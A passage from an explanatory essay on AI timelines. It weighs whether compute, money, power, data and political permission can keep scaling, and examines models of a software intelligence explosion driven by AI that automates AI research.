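Developers can also make up for a lack of continual learning, more slowly, by training a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and each release can include lessons from the last. This doesn't help much at a small firm whose habits appear in nobody's training data. But an AI company automating its own research owns the records of that work and can train on them whenever it likes. A lack of continual learning is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of HLMI in the next few years than to forecasts of an Automated Coder.

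## Will money, chips, power and political permission keep coming?

If developers already have most of the ideas they need, the arrival of human-level AI depends largely on how fast they can buy computing power and whether anyone stops them. They are now buying it on a scale that would have seemed implausible ten years ago. Accelerated forecasts assume they can keep doing so for at least a few more years.

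### The crash program

An older argument for early human-level AI is that nobody has seriously tried to build it. On this view, a government that funded AI as the United States once funded the atomic bomb and the Moon landing could have it decades sooner.

In their poll at the 2009 conference on general AI, Baum and colleagues asked how respondents' dates for milestones such as the Turing test would change if the field received $100 billion a year. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the dates moved by only a few years, although a typo gave some respondents a figure of $1 billion, which may have reduced the effect.

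*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports why respondents doubted that more funding would speed up progress. Many thought that progress required theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and feared that the money would go to the wrong projects. Several expected it to slow the field down by turning scholars into fundraisers and administrators. Some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning against funding a single approach. These doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents were the people most likely to receive the money.

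The economists' equation for research effort suggests they had a point. With the $\lambda$ of 0.4 that *GATE* uses, a hundredfold increase in research input makes progress only about 6.3 times as fast, and that gain fades over time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024) that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect the biggest American technology companies to spend $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of GDP. That is five times the peak share of either program, though much of the computing power will serve customers rather than research.

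The programs are a worse guide to what money can achieve. By 1942 physicists understood in principle how a bomb would work, and most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on factories for making uranium and plutonium. AI researchers in 2009 had no agreed method to spend $100 billion on, so the respondents may well have been right about 2009. But they seem to have pictured the money paying for researchers, and it eventually went mostly on computers, which made decades-old designs work. The largest sums also came after researchers had seen how much language models improved with scale. A crash program can therefore bring human-level AI much closer if the remaining problem is mostly production, but it can't be relied on to supply a missing idea.

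### Counting factors of ten

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that scale would be enough in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He bases this on projecting how many times effective compute will grow tenfold.

Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 factors of ten between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He likens the change in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Training compute had been growing roughly threefold a year, or about half a factor of ten, and better algorithms had been adding about as much again. His best guess is that effective compute will grow by about five more factors of ten in the four years to the end of 2027, enough for another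 jump in ability of the same size.

Aschenbrenner adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling," which means changes that let people use abilities a model already has, such as letting it reason step by step, giving it tools and training it on human feedback. On METR's tests of AI agents, such changes raised the same underlying GPT-4 model's score from 5% to nearly 40%. He expected more of them to turn chatbots into something like remote coworkers that could work on a project for weeks. He didn't convert these gains into factors of ten, so they come on top of the five.

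His annual rates give four factors of ten in four years. He reaches five partly because he thought a training cluster costing over $100 billion was plausible by the end of 2027. Current growth rates come close to his total without assuming such a cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* put algorithmic progress at about threefold to fourfold a year.

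| Factors of ten | Aschenbrenner's rate, per year | Current rate, per year | Four years at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.5 | about 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | about 1.2 | 4.8 |

The current growth rates of training compute and algorithmic progress are both less certain than they look. Grok 4, still the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, used about 25 times as much computing power as GPT-4 and finished nearly three years later. That is only half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year, although developers now publish so little that larger runs have probably gone unrecorded. Algorithmic progress is even harder to measure. If the 60-fold annual rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applied to the best models, the four-year total would be about ten orders of magnitude instead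 of five.

The weakest step in the argument is from effective compute to ability. Counting factors of ten shows how large the next increase in compute will be, but only the school analogy connects that increase to the work of an AI researcher. A reader who thinks research requires something high-school exams don't measure can accept every number and still reject the conclusion.

### The largest training run of 2030

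Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded in 2024 that a training run of about $2\times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4. For each possible bottleneck, the report conservatively estimates the supply in 2030 and calculates the largest run it would allow, assuming the run lasts two to nine months. For power and chips, it also assumes that one company could gather only 10% to 40% of the supply for distributed training. On these estimates, electricity would be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing.

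Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends could continue to the end of the decade. At fivefold growth a year, a successor to Grok 4 would pass $2\times 10^{29}$ FLOP in the spring of 2029. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) focuses on a different obstacle. It argues that the leading companies are growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips and will soon reach the limits of what the world can afford to build.

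The data centers themselves give a sense of the distance left. The usual unit is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million of them. If they ran at a third of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform

$$1.5\times 10^{6}\times\frac{10^{15}}{3}\times 8.6\times 10^{6}\approx 4\times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP},$$

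about nine times Grok 4's total. A run of $2\times 10^{29}$ would need about 26 million H100 equivalents for nine months. That is more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, which came to about 20 million.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site would have about 5 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, but the largest one planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Because a site of this size takes about two years to build, most sites that will open by then should already be under construction. The shortfall is small, but it may be an early sign that growth is slowing.

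A developer can also spread a run over several sites, if the chips can exchange data fast enough. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates that, with 2024 technology, runs above $2\times 10^{28}$ FLOP could not finish efficiently within three months, because moving data would take too long. The 2030 run is ten times larger, so it would need a longer schedule, faster connections or training methods that exchange less data.

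### Chips and packaging

According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. It sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

AI companies can get more processors by taking production capacity from phones and other products. In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated that AI used less than 10% of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the fast memory itself had less spare capacity because both are more specialized for AI. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency still listed shortages of both among the limits on growth, but these shortages haven't prevented large increases. Epoch AI's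 *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the rest of the gain came from a shift to more powerful ones.

So far, the leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates, tentatively, that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Two companies that started with 20% and grew fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled each year would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Well before then, their growth would have to slow toward the world's rate, or the world's stock would have to grow much faster.

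### Electricity

AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projects that the world's data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. Enlit World puts their 2025 use at about 485 terawatt-hours. The agency attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI, and that share equals an extra 44 gigawatts of continuous demand.

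That increase would be enough for Epoch AI's 2030 training run. Its 2024 estimate was that a campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of $10^{28}$ to $3\times 10^{29}$ FLOP, and even the largest campus would use only about a ninth of the new supply. The increase is far too small for the trillion-dollar, 100-gigawatt cluster that Aschenbrenner projected for around 2030, which would use 876 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously.

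Aschenbrenner thought American natural gas could power it. He estimated this would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in under a year, and about $100 billion worth of power plants. He thought the remaining obstacles, mainly permits and climate commitments, were self-imposed. The agency's outlook identifies obstacles that are harder to remove by decree, including shortages of power equipment and long waits for grid connections. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support. But a projection based on stated policies reflects what governments currently intend, and a government that treated AI as a wartime priority could probably do more.

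### Training data

Aschenbrenner took the shortage of training text seriously in 2024. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion fragments of text, and a standard copy of much of the internet contained about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Developers can reuse text, but he cites research in which further repetition brought almost no benefit after 16 rounds.

The scaling results of Hoffmann and colleagues show how soon this becomes a problem. Their best model used 20 fragments of text per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each fragment. A run of $C$ FLOP in the same proportions therefore needs

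$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

fragments. The 30 trillion would be enough for about $3\times 10^{26}$ FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. A run of $2\times 10^{29}$ would need about 800 trillion, and repeating the 30 trillion 16 times gives only 480 trillion. Images, video and private records would add to the supply, but developers can't simply continue the recipe of 2022 to the end of the decade.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its own training material. Progress has sped up since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best models have since gained 14 points a year on an Epoch AI index, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The shortage of text has therefore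 not stopped progress, as many people feared it would, but a shortage of good tasks with checkable answers still could.

### Money

Spending is the hardest trend to extend, because it can't outgrow the economy for long. World investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. That is roughly double what Aschenbrenner projected for 2026. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and four more years at that rate would bring world investment to over $8 trillion in 2030, around 6% of world output. That would be a larger share than in Aschenbrenner's precedent, Britain's railway boom, when railway investment averaged about 4% of one country's GDP a year from 1841 to 1850.

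In June 2026, Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The Bank of England warned in late November that debt from this spending was adding to risks in the financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." It also thought share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

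Demand is strong for now. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If demand like this spread across the economy, it could pay for several more years of growth. A financial crash would hurt future growth more than present capacity, since existing chips would keep working whoever owned them.

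Even without a crash, the leading companies can't keep increasing their computing power fourfold a year by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once their share stops rising, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep up that pace, even allowing for better chips. Starting from about $1 trillion, it could do so only if AI were already dramatically speeding up economic growth.

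### Soon or much later

These limits suggest that human-level AI will arrive either fairly soon or much later. Aschenbrenner argues that people should be uncertain about how much effective compute it needs, rather than spreading their uncertainty evenly over calendar years. The chance of arrival in a given year then depends on how much new ground developers cover:

$$\text{chance per year}=\text{chance per factor of ten}\times\text{factors of ten per year}.$$

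Suppose someone is sure that human-level AI will arrive within the next 12 factors of ten, and thinks it is equally likely to arrive in each. Each factor then has a probability of about 8%. At 1.2 factors a year, the chance is 10% a year, or 40% by the end of 2030. If growth then slows to 0.3 factors a year, the chance falls to 2.5% a year, and the last of the 12 factors takes until 2054.

A drop of that size is plausible. If spending stopped growing, computing power would eventually grow only as fast as chips improved. Chip performance per dollar has been rising 49% a year. That is 0.17 factors of ten, about a quarter of the current growth in training compute. *Slowdown After 2028* likewise expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Aschenbrenner adds that chip designers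 can specialize for AI only once, and that laboratories will eventually have hired most of the available talent.

People have predicted a slowdown before. In a 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Bergal noted that the computing power used in the largest experiments had been growing 11.5-fold a year. Starting from a $10 million experiment in 2018, spending alone could sustain that pace only until 2022, when an experiment would cost about 1% of US GDP. Growth did slow, to about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's measure, but models kept improving quickly. Bergal had left that possibility open, since better algorithms might compensate.

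They might do so again, and AI that does research could sustain progress if budgets stop rising. There is already some sign that developers can get more from each chip. Epoch AI found that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But if researchers need ever more computing power for experiments to find better algorithms, progress in algorithms still depends partly on it. Whitfill and colleagues assumed this, and so expected delays of several years.

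The argument also depends on what AI still lacks. If human-level AI needs an idea that someone could have in any year, the annual chance of reaching it needn't fall just because data centers grow more slowly. But if human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2030, people who hold the scaling view would have reason to move their expected date back by many years, rather than one year at a time.

### Deliberate slowdown

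Even with enough money, chips and power, developers might hold back, or governments might make them. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President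 Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios, so the companies' support doesn't guarantee that it will become law.

The waiting period would matter most if AI research were moving very fast. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months, and each one helps build the next. Waiting 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and cut the pace by a quarter to a third. If AI had shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would stretch it to three or four and cut the pace by two thirds to three quarters. Companies could recover some of the lost time by preparing experiments and installing chips while they waited.

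The shortest forecasts don't account for interruptions to money, chips, power or political permission. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast for AI that can replace the best human researchers assumes no substantial slowdown, so readers who want an overall probability have to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves. For example, someone who thinks such AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, would put the overall chance at 45%.

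## Could AI that does AI research set off a feedback loop?

AI companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computing power, and they can't train and hire people fast enough to make up for it. AI that did the research could ease both problems. Better AI would do more research, which would produce better AI. The forecasts of the fastest progress depend on how strong this feedback loop is.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'"

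*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes the word "unquestionably," because improvements may become harder to find. Each machine could build a better one forever and the total gain could still be small. If the first successor is 10% more capable, the next is 5% more capable than that, and the gain keeps halving, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

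### The software version of the argument

Recent versions of the argument concentrate on software, because chip factories take years to build. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They suppose that AI can do everything a remote research worker at an AI company does, and that the company never gets another chip. An explosion then follows if all of these hold:

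1. The company's computers can run far more AI researchers than it has human ones.
2. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or better ones.
3. The extra research labor more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.
4. Nothing else that research needs, such as computing power for experiments, holds it back.

Eth and Davidson expect that a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Research would therefore speed up as soon as AI could do the work, even if no explosion followed.

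### When growth speeds up and when it fades

The economists' equation for research shows when the loop feeds itself. If $A$ is software efficiency and $R$ is research input, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of computers. Software that needs half the computing power can run in twice as many copies, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. Setting $A=1$ at the moment AI takes over, when efficiency is growing at the rate $g_0$, gives

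$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=g_0A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if the returns to research, $r=\lambda/\beta$, are above 1 and slows if they are below 1.

Suppose the initial jump in research labor has cut the doubling time to three months, from about seven and a half months when efficiency triples every year. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 throughout, the runs go like this:

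| | $r=0.8$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 5.6 months | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 11.2 months | 3 months | 1.0 month |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 42 months | 30 months | 24 months |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 125 months | 60 months | 37 months |

With $r$ at 1.25, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 56 months, so it must stop being accurate before then. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden think that once AI takes over the research, efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. They equate that with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

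With $r$ at 0.8, growth slows over time, but the run still reaches a thousandfold gain in three and a half years. At a tripling a year, the same gain would take more than six years. Someone can therefore reject the explosion and still expect a lot of progress to come early. In these examples, the initial jump in labor matters more over the first two years than whether $r$ is above or below 1.

### Where the estimates of r come from

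In 2023, Davidson put the software loop into a larger model that also included rising investment and the gradual automation of other work. He allowed for the loop either to fade or to sustain itself. According to a summary in a discussion of *The AI explosion might never happen*, his median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

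Most estimates of $r$ divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are about 0.92 and 0.86, so $r$ is about 1.07.

The efficiency figure relies heavily on judgment. Eth and Davidson start from an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves every 8 months, but this leaves out improvements made after initial training. Another estimate, that the cost of running a model halves every 3.6 months, includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They chose a figure between the two, about 6 months.

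Tadepalli compares the result with earlier estimates, including those in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Estimate | Central value of $r$ | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
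| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Several areas of AI |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and the ranges probably understate the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple every year, which makes $r$ exactly 1. They also list published growth rates for efficiency that range from 1.5-fold a year in small models to tenfold a year for all improvements together. If research input still triples every year, those rates would put $r$ between 0.4 and 2.1.

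Laboratories have also been adding chips as well as people, so measuring research input by headcount alone credits the people with some of what the chips achieved. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would do more to settle it than further analysis of old trends.

Tadepalli also objects that the standard equation treats the number and quality of researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much work a given computer does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only the work per computer improves, research is held up by the tasks that still need people.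 If only the share of tasks improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more of them.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks, assuming that research tasks vary in length much as METR's test tasks do. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60% of the work that only humans could do. This seems fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency is on the borderline. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The 49% mostly reflects how little anyone knows about efficiency, which alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

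### Do more researchers help without more computers?

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes computing power. A laboratory that suddenly had a million AI researchers and no new chips would have far more ideas than it could try.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Good researchers can choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and learn more from each. If this works well enough, labor and experimental compute are substitutes, and more labor keeps speeding up research. If every idea needs a large experiment no matter how good the researcher is, labor and compute are complements, and extra labor soon achieves very little.

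The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily companies can replace researchers with computing. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company minimizing its costs will use about $\sigma$% more computing per researcher. Economists call the two substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Davidson works through an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a formula in which $\sigma$ is about 0.83. If compute $K$ and labor $L$ have equal weight, research effort is

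$$F=\left(\tfrac12K^{-0.2}+\tfrac12L^{-0.2}\right)^{-5}.$$

With compute fixed at 1, ten times the labor gives 2.8 times the effort, and a hundred times the labor gives 6 times. Even unlimited labor gives only 32 times the effort, close to Davidson's figure of about 30. This ceiling rules out an explosion, but research could still become many times faster than it is now before reaching it.

The best-known attempt to measure $\sigma$ produced conflicting results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

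Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments about as large as the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

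If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that $r$ be above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu calculate that progress would explode only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves. They find this fairly implausible, and the long history of diminishing returns to research supports them.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, since it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10%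 to final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of an experiment, but a ratio of nine to one is hard to reconcile with one to three.

The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the change moved the estimate from above the threshold to below it.

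One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so neither limits the other. Eth and Davidson point out that better methods have made experiments more efficient in the past. But this reply fails if experiments must be as large as the best models. Better methods would then make those models more powerful without letting the laboratory run more full-sized experiments.

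So the dispute depends largely on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. That one-time gain would help enormously, but to remove the bottleneck for good, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from relatively smaller experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a related problem with training compute. If laboratories stopped building larger models, methods that mainly help large models would be of little use until computing power caught up. But researchers may have found such methods because their models were growing, and might find different ones if growth stopped.

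### How long each round takes

An AI system that does AI research can't benefit from a better successor until that successor has been trained, which takes months. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that models of the feedback loop usually neglect this delay, which he calls the generation time.

In an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI designs faster chips, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each round instead takes at least a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and growth can't become infinite in that time, however large each gain is.

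Eth and Davidson reply that better methods could shorten training runs as well as improve their results. Ord accepts that this could speed up the loop a lot, but doubts that anyone can bring the generation time close to zero. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the loop, then grow steadily at a much higher rate, then level off. He also warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of research into every year.

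### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's present strength by multiplying three numbers: the returns to research, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with software efficiency. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They take the first number as 1 and the third as 6.5, so the loop sustains itself only if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

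So far AI seems to have sped up research by less than that. Anthropic's best public model in mid-2026 scored 16 points more than its model of February 2025, and the company's staff reported getting four times as much done with AI. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, because staff probably overestimate the benefit and labor is only part of research. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the past year and a half may be a poor guide to next year.

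Naam (2026) draws a much more skeptical conclusion from the same model in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* Naam, a technology writer who correctly forecast the fall in solar power's cost, calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that large improvements in AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that progress shows no sign of runaway growth. The resources needed to maintain the present pace are growing exponentially, so better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing.

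If the loop were as weak as Naam's, Cunningham and colleagues' other figures would imply that those 16 points raised research effort by about 30% to 60%, rather than fourfold. The smaller increase is believable, since faster coding doesn't supply more chips for experiments.

Naam's argument is more convincing as a reply to people who think an explosion has already begun than as a forecast, because the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the tasks that now hold research back. Naam still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

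These calculations also leave out money. Better AI earns more, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. This loop is slower than the software one, but it doesn't depend on holding computing power fixed, and it is clearly already running.

### The chain in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned the argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because, when they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought it was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

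The story depends on a series of milestones, each with a multiplier for how much faster AI research goes than it would with people alone. The first is a superhuman coder: using 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. In the forecast behind the scenario, this stage has a multiplier of 5. The multiplier rises to 25 with a superhuman AI researcher, and to 250 with one far beyond the best human researchers.

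The forecasters dated each milestone by estimating how long people alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then dividing by the multiplier, which keeps rising along the way. At 25 times human speed, ten years of work takes about five months, which is how several decades of research can fit between the spring and winter of 2027.

In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, research ends up going 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI. The article suggests AI might achieve this by choosing experiments 10 times as well, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that now waste half of them, and using a 25th of the computing power. Multiplying 10, 5, 2 and 25 gives 2,500. Each of those gains would be remarkable, and nobody has shown that the last one is possible.

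The first multiplier deserves at least as much attention, because people have to reach that stage without much help from AI. Second Thoughts points out that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. Research also speeds up by less than labor productivity does, so a fivefold speedup from coding alone seems too high unless AI also gets better at deciding what to try.

### The AI Futures Model

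The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has since replaced the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model, which represents the loop step by step. Human engineers and AI supply coding labor, which combines with experimental compute to determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running, determines how much the company learns from each. The results improve software efficiency, which raises effective compute. That makes AI better at coding and research taste, and the loop repeats.

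To produce a date, the forecasters have to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They first did this by extending METR's time-horizon trend until AI could complete tasks of some chosen length. But nobody knows what length is enough, or whether any finite length is. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods, one based on labor uplift in coding and the other on revenue.

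They prefer labor uplift, and a simplified version of their method fits in one line. If uplift is $u_0$ today, the part above 1 doubles every $d$ months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $u^*$, then it arrives after

$$t=d\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}$$

months. Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. They give 21 months, or May 2028.

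The threshold is the most arbitrary of the three numbers, but it matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. If today's uplift were 1.2 instead of 2, the date would slip a year, to May 2029. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring the date forward to November 2027.

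The revenue method extends the relationship between AI capability and the leading company's sales, which have grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. It then relies on a guess about how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. This method is less direct, since sales also depend on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found somewhat reassuring. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but they say they may have favored numbers that fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple version before choosing his own inputs.

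Almost every other part of the model also depends on judgment. The authors choose how much weight to give each method, how quickly research taste improves and how much better the best researchers' taste is than a typical researcher's (about four times, by their estimates). They then adjust the output for whatever the model leaves out. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. All three have since moved to earlier dates, but the August spread shows how much people can disagree while using the same equations.

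The August version also began to include the time it takes to train a model with improved methods. This change made very fast progress after an Automated Coder less likely, which is consistent with Ord's argument about generation time.

### What forecasters made of the argument

In their 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that six years of progress would be compressed into two before 2029, a milder acceleration than the one in *AI 2027*. The median specialist in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

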